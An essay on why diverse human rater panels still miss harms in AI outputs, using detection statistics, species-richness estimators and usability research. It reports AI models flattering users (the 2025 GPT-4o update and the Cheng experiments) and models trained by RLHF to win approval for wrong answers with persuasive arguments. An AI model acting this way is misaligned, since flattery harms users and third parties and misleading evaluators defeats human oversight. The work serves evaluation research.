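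GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same definition of toxicity, so we can't tell from the scores whether a model learned a concern that only a few raters held. Ali and colleagues could find out by asking the raters whom the majority overruled to judge the trained models' replies. How the ratings were combined seems to have affected the toxicity scores more than who gave the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's, about half the gap between averaging and majority voting.

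## Estimating what a panel has not yet found

No rule for combining ratings can recover an objection that no rater raised. If no rater mentions that a picture is humiliating, a developer won't learn this by keeping every comment instead of taking a majority vote. But the developer can estimate how likely its panel was to miss a harm of that kind and, very roughly, how many kinds of harm the panel has missed.

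### The chance that somebody notices

If each rater notices a harm with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n raters notices it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose 40% of a group would notice a certain harm, the group forms 5% of the population, and nobody else would notice. The probability p that a rater drawn at random from the population notices the harm is then 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A panel of twenty such raters finds the harm 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰), while a panel of five raters from the group finds it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). A random panel would need about 126 people to match that rate. If p is zero for everyone the developer recruits, adding more of these raters will not find the harm.

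Most of the advantage comes from knowing which group to recruit. Without that knowledge, recruiting equally from every group helps only a little. If a developer divides the population into 20 groups of equal size and takes five people from each, this panel of 100 also has a 92% chance of finding the harm, compared with 87% for 100 people drawn at random. With one person from each group, the chance is 40%, compared with 33% for 20 people drawn at random.

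### Raters who miss the same things

The formula underestimates how much a panel misses because raters on one panel tend to miss the same things. If the instructions show three pictures of stab wounds, all the raters start looking for blood. If they all read only English, none of them will catch an insult that depends on a second meaning in Tamil. A platform that pays by the task attracts people who work fast, and they may all skim the end of a long reply.

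Suppose a developer could write its instructions in many ways. Each rater has a 40% chance of noticing a harm under half of the possible versions, and no chance under the other half. The average chance is 20%, so the formula gives an 89% chance that at least one of ten raters will find the harm. But if all ten read the same version, the chance is just under 50%, and a hundred raters would hardly do better. Giving five of the ten a second version, written independently, raises the chance to 71%.

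For two raters who miss a harm with probabilities q₁ and q₂,

P(both miss) = q₁q₂ + c,

where c is the covariance of their misses, which is positive if they tend to miss the same things. If each misses 60% of harms, two independent raters both miss 36%. Two with the same training might both miss 50%, and two whose knowledge is complementary could both miss as few as 20%. Varied recruitment widens coverage to the extent that it lowers c.

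Choosing raters because they agree can narrow the range of values a panel covers. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulates people marking objects in images and measures their agreement. The agreement score rises when raters follow the same convention and falls when two sizeable groups follow different ones. A developer that recruits raters to get a high score will therefore tend to choose people who miss the same things.

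Shared blind spots also explain a well-known claim that "diversity trumps ability". Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated searchers that each used their own set of step lengths to search for the highest of many points on a loop. When Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, nine randomly chosen solvers reached an average height of 94.8 out of 100, compared with 92.5 for the nine that did best alone. The best solvers often had the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

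Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Thompson (2014) criticises in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* for nearly assuming its conclusion. They assume that no solver always succeeds alone, that the whole pool together always succeeds, and that identical copies of one solver add nothing. It follows easily that the whole pool beats many copies of the best solver. For a rating panel, the second assumption would mean that any given harm is noticeable to at least one member, and a developer doesn't know whether that is true. The third is an extreme case of shared misses, in which the raters all miss the same harms. People from the same group are not copies, which is why five of them found the harm 92% of the time in the example and one found it 40% of the time.

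Grim and colleagues report that later replies answered much of Thompson's critique, but they also found that the result typically reverses when success on one problem predicts success on similar ones, as one would expect of real expertise. The theorem is a poor guide to demographic recruitment in any case because, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains, diversity in the study meant different ways of solving problems, not necessarily differences in race, gender or age.

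### Evidence from usability tests

For decades, software testers have measured how many usability problems they miss. They look for problems by watching people use an interface or by asking evaluators to inspect it. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, found that evaluators working alone caught only 20% to 51% of the problems.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, applied the detection formula to whole lists of problems from 11 studies:

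Found(n) = N × [1 − (1 − λ)^n],

where N is the total number of problems and λ is the chance that one person finds the average problem. The average λ was 0.31. At that rate, if an interface has 40 problems, the first person finds about 12, the fifth adds about three and the tenth adds fewer than one. But λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, so five people would find anywhere from 47% to 99% of the problems. For a medium-sized project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that the ratio of benefit to cost was highest with four evaluations, and that up to 16 were worth paying for.

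One of their examples shows how a curve can level off too early. Three groups evaluated a telephone banking system with 16 known problems: 31 people with no usability training, 19 usability specialists and 14 specialists in both usability and that kind of interface. The curves fitted to both specialist groups predicted a total of 16 problems, but the curve for the untrained group predicted 12. A manager with only the untrained group's results would have thought the search almost complete after 15 people, although the estimate left out a quarter of the known problems. A safety panel's list of harms could likewise stop growing because its members have already listed the harms they can easily notice.

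Evaluators also find different problems when they watch the same sessions. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they listed 93 problems. All four found only 20% of these, and 46% appeared on just one person's list. Hertzum and Jacobsen later found that agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across several methods, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*.

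The usual measure of this agreement is the number of problems two evaluators both find, divided by the number that either finds. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 such results and found a median of 27%. In the nine where evaluators had watched the same participants, the median was 59%. The comparison is rough because the studies differed, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference between evaluators comes from what each one saw. A developer that gives new raters new items could likewise credit the raters with finding harms that anyone would have found in those items.

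High agreement between evaluators isn't evidence that their list is complete. If an interface has 40 problems and two evaluators with the same training both find the same 20, they agree perfectly but have missed the other 20.

### When interviews stop producing new themes

Researchers often keep interviewing until they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* reports that Guest, Bunce and Johnson reached saturation by the twelfth of the 60 interviews they analysed. Their interviewees were fairly similar to one another. Hagaman and Wutich, who worked across several sites and cultures, needed 20 to 40 interviews to reach saturation for themes the sites shared.

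Francis and colleagues proposed a stopping rule, such as analysing ten interviews and then stopping once three more have produced no new themes. This works for common themes but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose ten themes are still missing and each interviewee has a 2% chance of mentioning each one. There is then a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that three interviews in a row will produce none of them. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* also cites statistical work showing that small samples recover only the most common themes. A developer who stops recruiting when three new raters repeat familiar complaints would be most likely to miss the concerns of small groups.

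### Estimating how many kinds of harm are missing

Ecologists have a better method for a similar problem, estimating how many species live in a place when they have seen only some of them. Species that turn up constantly say little about the ones still unseen, while those that turn up once or twice say a good deal. For a panel, let f₁ be the number of types of harm that exactly one rater reported and f₂ the number that exactly two reported. Chao's lower bound for the total is

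observed types + f₁² / (2 × f₂).

Suppose 20 raters report 30 types of harm, of which eight are each reported by only one rater and four by exactly two. The formula adds 8² / (2 × 4) = 8 unreported types, which suggests a total of at least 38.

Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, show where the formula comes from. If each type receives λ reports on average, and the reports follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events), the ratio of types reported once to types never reported is about λ. The ratio of types reported twice to types reported once is about λ/2. Writing f₀ for the number never reported,

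f₁ / f₀ ≈ λ = 2f₂ / f₁, so f₀ ≈ f₁² / (2f₂).

In the example, λ is 1. If the missing types are that easy to notice, another 20 raters would find about five of the eight (8 × (1 − e⁻¹)).

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give a version for data that record only whether each observer detected each type. It multiplies the added term by (T − 1)/T, where T is the number of observers, so with 20 raters the addition falls from 8 to 7.6. They also show that the result is a lower bound when some types are harder to detect than others. For example, if there were 40 further harms that each rater had only a one in a thousand chance of reporting, 20 raters would report fewer than one of them on average. The estimate of missing types would rise from 8 to just under 10, although about 47 were missing.

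The bound can still be more informative than a fitted curve. In Nielsen and Landauer's largest study, 15 users revealed 145 problems in an office program, 76 of which occurred with only one user. Their curve predicted 166 problems in all. Chao and Colwell's formula would suggest at least 184, even if all the other 69 problems had occurred with exactly two users, the case that gives the lowest estimate.

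### How harm reports break the assumptions

Chao and Colwell assume that observers are a random, independent sample and that each type has its own fixed chance of detection. A panel recruited through one platform is at best a random sample of that platform's workers, so the estimate covers only the harms that more of those workers would report on the same form, about similar items. If the instructions keep raters from thinking of humiliation, hardly anyone reports it, so it adds almost nothing to f₁ or f₂.

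Raters who talk to each other also distort the counts. Suppose four of the eight harms with a single report came up in conversation, and one more rater then reported each of them. Then f₁ falls from 8 to 4, f₂ rises from 4 to 8, and the estimated total falls from 38 to 31. The list looks almost complete even though the panel has found nothing new. This is another reason for raters to write their reports before any discussion.

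A report can also be a mistake. If four of the eight single reports were misclicks or misreadings, the panel found only 26 types and the estimate should be 28. In biology, sequencing errors can similarly look like new species, and Schmitz and Rahmann note that biologists often delete anything seen only once. Doing this with a safety panel would discard many of the harms that varied raters are there to find. Checking each single report with the rater who made it, or with someone who knows the subject, is slower but avoids that loss.

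The most awkward problem is deciding what counts as one type of harm. Suppose one rater objects that a picture mocks a man's stammer, and another objects that a different picture mocks a woman's limp. The estimate depends heavily on whether the analyst records two types with one report each, or a single type, mocking disability, with two reports.

| How the analyst sorts the same reports | Types found | f₁ | f₂ | Estimated total |
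|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sorting | 30 | 8 | 4 | 38 |
| Merges four single reports into two types | 28 | 4 | 6 | 29 |
| Splits two types with two reports each into four | 32 | 12 | 2 | 68 |

Usability researchers call this the matcher effect, because someone has to decide whether two descriptions match. Sauro found only one study in his review that explained how matches were decided. An estimate for a panel would be more believable if two analysts sorted the reports separately, without knowing who wrote them, and published both results. The estimate is still useful for comparing panels if the same analysts sort every panel's reports by the same rules.

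### Uses in testing AI systems

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an AI system's next session is to contain a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 200 failure reports include eight types that appear only once, about 4% of further reports should reveal a new type. However, a developer who recalculates an ordinary confidence limit after every session, and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of a lucky run.

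Li and colleagues avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets against a claim, for example that at least 10% of sessions would still reveal a new failure. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with 1 unit. Each session without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each new failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the claim is true, the bets don't favour the gambler, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. A developer who stops at 20 can therefore check the total as often as it likes. Reaching 20 takes 62 sessions if none reveals a new failure, and each new failure adds about 12 more. The full method also averages over different bet sizes and starting times.

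The method was tested on records of people working with coding agents. A language model identified the failures, which were sorted into 538 categories. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A version that checked only some of the automatic labels needed 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions.

This guarantee covers the share of future sessions with an unseen failure, so it gives little indication of how many kinds of harm remain. At a threshold of 1%, a chatbot with a million conversations a day could still have nearly 10,000 a day containing a failure nobody saw in testing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores how serious a failure is. The guarantee also requires every real failure to have some chance of being labelled correctly, and condescension has no chance if the checker never recognises it.

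Other researchers have applied similar estimates to model outputs. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model could give in answer to one prompt. Li and colleagues cite work that applies the Good–Turing estimate to AI evaluation. They also cite a 2018 study by Böhme that treats software bugs as species. Curves of how many kinds of failure turn up as testing continues are harder to find. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that existing lists of language-model errors give only the final number of categories.

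No estimate of this kind for a diverse safety panel has turned up in this literature. DIVE's written comments would allow a first attempt. Analysts could sort them into types of harm and calculate how many types smaller panels would have found. If y of T raters reported a type, a random panel of t of them includes at least one of those y with probability

1 − C(T − y, t) / C(T, t),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number for a panel of that size. The researchers could compare mixed panels with equally large panels of White men, say, and then shuffle the demographic labels to see how big a difference arises by chance. Since DIVE's raters saw different images and many wrote nothing, the result would be a rough one.

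### More items or more raters

A developer who can afford a fixed number of ratings has to choose between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. Homan and colleagues found that, for comparing two models, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items. Pandita and colleagues found that the best number also depends on whether the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items. On one measure of error, accounting for these habits raised the best number of raters for the DICES dataset from 40 to 100.

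Finding new harms calls for dividing the ratings differently. Suppose 1% of items show a certain harm, each rater who sees such an item has a 20% chance of noticing the harm, and the developer can afford 1,000 ratings.

| Items | Ratings per item | Chance that somebody notices the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 86% |
| 100 | 10 | 59% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |

With only ten items, the harm probably never appears, so the extra raters have nothing to notice.

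The number of raters also matters when few people would notice the harm. Suppose one item in ten shows the harm, and 2% of people always recognise it while the rest never do. If 20 people each rate 50 different items, the chance of finding it is 33%, because probably none of the 20 would recognise it. If 200 people each rate five, the chance is 81%. The developer pays for 1,000 ratings either way, but the larger panel adds the cost of recruiting and training ten times as many people.

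With only one rating per item, a developer can't be sure whether a flag marks a real problem or a mistake. The developer could split the work into two rounds. In the first, many people would each rate a few different items, and in the second, additional raters would judge only the flagged items. The second round should include people with relevant knowledge, or most of the new raters may dismiss a harm that one person noticed in the first.

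## Harms that no rater in the panel would report

A second round of rating can't help with an item that nobody flagged in the first. Some of these misses are due to chance, and estimates such as Chao's allow for them, but others would happen with almost any panel. For example, if an image generator draws nearly every accountant as a man, a rater who sees only one picture sees an ordinary man at a desk and has nothing to flag. Raters can miss harms for at least five reasons, and recruiting a more varied panel helps with some much more than with others.

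| Why nobody flags the harm | Example | Would a more varied panel help? |
|---|---|---|
| It shows only across many outputs | Nearly every accountant is a man | Only if raters see many outputs together |
| It comes after the rating | Flattering advice makes someone less willing to apologise | Probably not much |
| The output looks right | A wrong answer comes with a persuasive argument | Only if it adds people with more knowledge |
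| It falls on someone who doesn't rate | A chatbot gives a 12-year-old bad advice | Yes for adults whom recruiters missed, much less for children and animals |
| Nobody has a name for it | Sexual harassment before the 1970s | Sometimes, if people who share the experience can talk |

### Harms that show only across many outputs

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give everyone similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions and collected 50 answers to each from every model. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

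Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each example. Each judgment concerned a single answer or a choice between two, so the raters could not have reported how similar the answers were to one another. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the largest cluster of answers compared it to a river. That is a good answer for one user, and only someone who had read dozens of them would mind the repetition.

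It isn't clear how much of this sameness is a fault of the models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to one request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the sameness. But nobody collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river. Time was also a topic that made sameness easier to find. It was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and 80.5% of the answers about it from their 15 models mentioned a river.

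Skewed portrayals are easier to recognise as a harm, and one DIVE item suggests how to make them visible. It contained several portraits, apparently for a prompt about murderers. Wang and colleagues report that 26 of roughly 32 raters chose "stereotype" as a reason for harm, and several commented that the pictures showed only Black people. If each rater had seen just one portrait, some might still have objected to it, but they could not have known that the others also showed Black people.

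A developer could do this deliberately by showing raters sets of outputs. If a generator draws accountants as men 90% of the time, a set of ten pictures will contain at least nine men 74% of the time, compared with about 1% for a generator that draws men and women equally often. Raters who saw all ten pictures at once would have good reason to object. A milder skew is harder to see. If 60% of the pictures show men, only 5% of sets will contain nine or more, and the developer would need to count about 200 pictures for an 80% chance of distinguishing this generator from a balanced one.

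Deciding what to count requires a varied panel, though the counting doesn't. One rater may notice that all the pictured accountants are men, another that none of them uses a wheelchair. Raters may also disagree about the right share, since some people want pictures to match the real workforce and others want equal numbers. People who see many outputs at work could also help. A teacher who reads thirty essays that all compare time to a river will spot the repetition, although each pupil was satisfied with the chatbot's help.

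### Harms that come after the rating

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Training also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a new signal, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on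 short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody reported sycophancy, even though the company had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI gave more weight to users' favourable average response than to this minority's vague unease, and launched the update. More test users, however varied, might have made the average look even more convincing, since their feedback mainly showed whether they liked the answers.

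Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how flattering advice affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people in the United States recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the rest to one instructed to treat it as unjustified. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

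| Question | Difference with the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|
| Were you in the right? | +1.03 |
| Are you willing to apologise or make amends? | −0.49 |
| How good were the chatbot's answers? | +0.46 |
| Would you use it again for such questions? | +0.61 |

Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, showed the same pattern. People gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship. Training a model on those ratings would encourage the behaviour that caused the harm.

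The results give little reason to expect that more varied users would have rated the advice differently. Gender, use of AI and agreeableness were related to how people rated the chatbots in general, but Cheng and colleagues found no trait that significantly changed the preference for flattery. Still, their experiments could easily have missed a difference in a small group. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 53 Asian participants in the live experiment. If they were evenly divided between the chatbots, the 95% confidence interval for that group's preference for flattery would extend about 0.8 points either way, which is more than the effect of 0.46. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may react differently to flattery.

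Another reason for caution is that the alternative to flattery was a chatbot that disapproved of the user, so some of the preference may be a dislike of being told off. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and a person who was in the right may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also asked about intentions straight after the conversation, so they didn't find out whether anyone lost a friend.

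Outsiders seem better able than users to notice flattery. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but 11 AI models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The forum's readers, like the models, knew only the writer's side of the story. A panel that judged advice given to somebody else might therefore catch flattery that the person receiving it enjoys. A panel can gain this diversity of roles regardless of its members' age or ethnicity.

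Following users for longer would show whether the harm occurs, but it would require many users. Suppose 10% of users ordinarily fall out with a close friend within six months, and flattering advice raises this to 12%. A developer would need about 3,800 users of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could do that, with users' consent. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o after about two days of monitoring how people used it, but that problem was an abrupt change in tone, and two days would be too short to detect a gradual decline in users' friendships.

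### Wrong answers that look right

Sometimes the harm is already in the output, but the output looks sound. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how often people approve wrong answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answers people approve.

The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. Each answer came with an argument for it. The evaluators approved 41.0% of the original model's wrong answers and 65.1% of those it gave after one version of the training, although its accuracy had barely improved. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to check a computer program. The share of faulty programs they approved rose by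 18.3 percentage points.

Later work casts doubt on whether the training was the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories short before they reached the model. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text lacked enough information to answer the question. The system that scored the answers never received the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good.

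Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the training with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found that the model's scores improved while its answers got worse. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. How often ordinary training makes models misleading is therefore uncertain, but people in the original experiment did approve many wrong answers when the arguments were persuasive and time was short.

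Evaluators of more varied ages or ethnicities would still have lacked time to read the story. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is perhaps fifteen minutes' reading. Technical knowledge and a good choice of checks also matter. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that did programming tasks and sometimes left a defect with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident even when they missed these defects. Some ran general checks that revealed nothing useful, and others had evidence of the defect but misread it.

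Experts can catch some of what untrained raters miss, especially if the developer tells them which claims to check. But experts also make mistakes, and the medical experts and fact-checkers in Cecil and Freedman's study sometimes disagreed about what counted as an error.

### Critiques written by AI models

A developer could also have an AI model write a critique of each output for the raters to read. If the model had access to many outputs, it could point out that the last hundred accountants in them were nearly all men, or that a chatbot never questions the user's account of a quarrel. The raters could then decide whether they minded these patterns.

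This works only if the critic finds the flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of research proposals in which one had a single planted flaw. The models failed to pick the sounder proposal in many pairs, and the order of the proposals affected their choice. Outside this test, a critic rarely has a sound version to compare with the flawed one, so it would probably do worse.

Raters may also fail to make good use of a critique. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple ways to help evaluators check a model they had been told was correct most of the time but not always. None gave an overall advantage. In one study, showing arguments for both possible answers did help when the model was wrong. In the other, evaluators became more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research online, even when those answers were wrong. Similarly, safety raters who see mostly harmless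 outputs might start to assume that the next one is harmless too, and a one-sided critique could strengthen that assumption.

Having every rater read the same critique can also make a varied panel's judgments less varied. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial using a paper that four conference reviewers had scored 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from one shared AI critique scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Four scores can't establish much, but they are consistent with people anchoring on what they have just read. If the reviewer who gave the 3 had seen a serious flaw that the critique left out, that flaw might have disappeared from the results. It would be safer for raters to record their own judgments before reading the critique, then record any changes.

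### People and animals who never rate

DIVE's youngest raters were 18, but children also use AI systems. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported talking to AI instead of people for serious conversations. It is reasonable to exclude children from a panel like DIVE's, since nobody should ask a 12-year-old to rate violent and sexual images. But without them, the results include a harm to children only if an adult thinks of it.

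Adults can often recognise harms to children if the item gives them a reason to. A rater may find a strict diet plan sensible for an adult and alarming for a child, but she can't make the distinction if she doesn't know who asked. DIVE's form asked about unspecified "others", but a form could instead ask how harmful a reply would be to a 12-year-old. Teachers and paediatricians could answer this from experience, and teenagers could judge milder items with their parents' consent. Nobody seems to have measured how much the more specific question would add.

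More varied recruitment is most useful for adults whom the usual methods miss. DIVE's raters were recruited through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. According to *Whose View of Safety?*, the panel included only men and women because it would have been hard to recruit enough people of other genders on Prolific for every combination of age and ethnicity. Offline recruitment could reach people who rarely use the internet, and local teams like those in Parrish and colleagues' project can reach people who don't work in English.

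Some people affected by a chatbot's reply would be absent from any panel because of their part in the situation. When a user complains to a chatbot about a friend, for example, the friend never sees the conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This harms the friend, who doesn't get an apology. A developer can't ask every such friend for a rating, but it can have some raters judge the reply from the friend's position.

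A rater panel can't include animals or people who haven't been born yet. Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot for the cheapest legal way to keep hens, and he is pleased when it recommends crowded cages. A varied panel may include someone who objects on the hens' behalf, but she can't say how much they suffer, and a panel without her may never raise the matter. A specialist in animal welfare would know more about the effects of the cages, just as an engineer can estimate whether a plan for storing chemical waste will fail in eighty years. Their expertise doesn't settle how much weight the hens or the future residents should get, so the developer has to make that decision openly.

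### Harms that nobody can name

Carmita Wood left her job because a professor had sexually harassed her. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she had to say why she had quit. The term "sexual harassment" didn't yet exist, so she gave "personal reasons", and the office refused her claim. The philosopher Miranda Fricker used Wood's case in 2007 as her main example of hermeneutical injustice, the disadvantage people suffer when their society has no concept for an important part of their experience (Fürst, 2023). As Bartlett (2022) summarises in *Children and Marginalization*, this happens because society has excluded these people from some part of its life, so their experiences never become part of its shared ideas.

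If a panel of women at that time had rated an advice column that told a secretary to laugh off her employer's touching, some of them might have felt that the advice was wrong without being able to say why. A form that listed only violence, obscenity and insult would have given them no way to record that feeling, and a free-text box would have helped only if they had found words for it.

Wood knew that something was wrong, but Wendy Sanford, another of Fricker's examples, blamed herself for her depression after giving birth until she learned that other women had the same condition. Someone in her position might have rated advice to pull herself together as fair. Adding more women like her to a panel would have brought in the relevant experience, but each might have blamed herself and flagged nothing.

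Talking to each other can help raters identify harms that they would not report separately. The name for what had happened to Wood came from a meeting where women planning a public event about such behaviour needed a term for it. A panel with one person from each of 30 groups may leave its members with nobody to compare experiences with, however diverse it looks. Recruiting several people who share an experience makes them more likely to discover that what each had thought was a private problem is common. DisaBench's workshops for disabled people are one way to organise this. Raters should still write down their own views before they talk, as Bond and colleagues recommend for groups. This advice rests on historical cases and on studies of people listing goals, since no experiment appears to have counted the new kinds of harm that raters name after talking.

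Forms could also let a rater mark an item as wrong without giving a reason, and somebody could then interview the raters who do so. OpenAI has adopted something similar since the GPT-4o update, promising to delay a launch because of testers' impressions even if its measurements look good. The drawback is that a developer needs time to investigate vague complaints, some of which will turn out to be unfounded.

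Once a harm has a name, people who have never experienced it can often learn to recognise it. A child may not know that an adult's behaviour towards them is abuse, although nearly every adult is familiar with the concept. In such cases, asking an adult who knows the signs whether a chatbot's reply was harmful would be more useful than asking the child.

### Whether an unreported harm is a harm

If nobody on a large and varied panel objects to an output, researchers who call it harmful may just be preferring their own values to everyone else's. They can test this by showing the raters what they missed and asking them again.

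Many unnoticed harms would pass that test easily. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct decisions, so an evaluator who had approved a wrong answer would presumably have withdrawn her approval after reading the relevant page of the story. She already cared about accuracy and lacked only the information. Wang and colleagues mention a related proposal by Sorensen and colleagues (2025) that safety evaluations consider the values people endorse on reflection.

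The answer is less certain for flattery. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may change once they can see the sycophancy, just as they stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere, but they didn't test this. In one experiment, telling people that advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not significantly weaken its effect on them, so a simple label probably won't be enough.

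A better test would show users how the same chatbot had answered the other person in the quarrel. If it had told both people they were right, many users might change their rating. Some people change an answer simply because they are asked again, so the researchers would need a comparison group that saw an equally long but irrelevant conversation. They would also have to present the evidence fairly, because a persuasive researcher, like a persuasive model, can influence whether people see a harm.

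Some raters will see the evidence and keep their original rating. If a user knows that a chatbot flatters everyone, enjoys it anyway and bears all the consequences herself, the case for calling it harmful is weak. The case may also be weak when language models give many people similar output, because an individual user who gets one good metaphor has no reason to care how many others received it. Any loss is to readers in general, who might reasonably disagree about how much it matters.

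A rater's informed approval counts for much less when the advice harms somebody else. The farmer may read everything about crowded cages and still rate the advice as excellent. His rating is good evidence of what he values, but not of whether the hens suffer. If the developer changes the chatbot's advice for the hens' sake, it is acting on a value that the farmer has considered and rejected, and it owes him and its other users an explanation.
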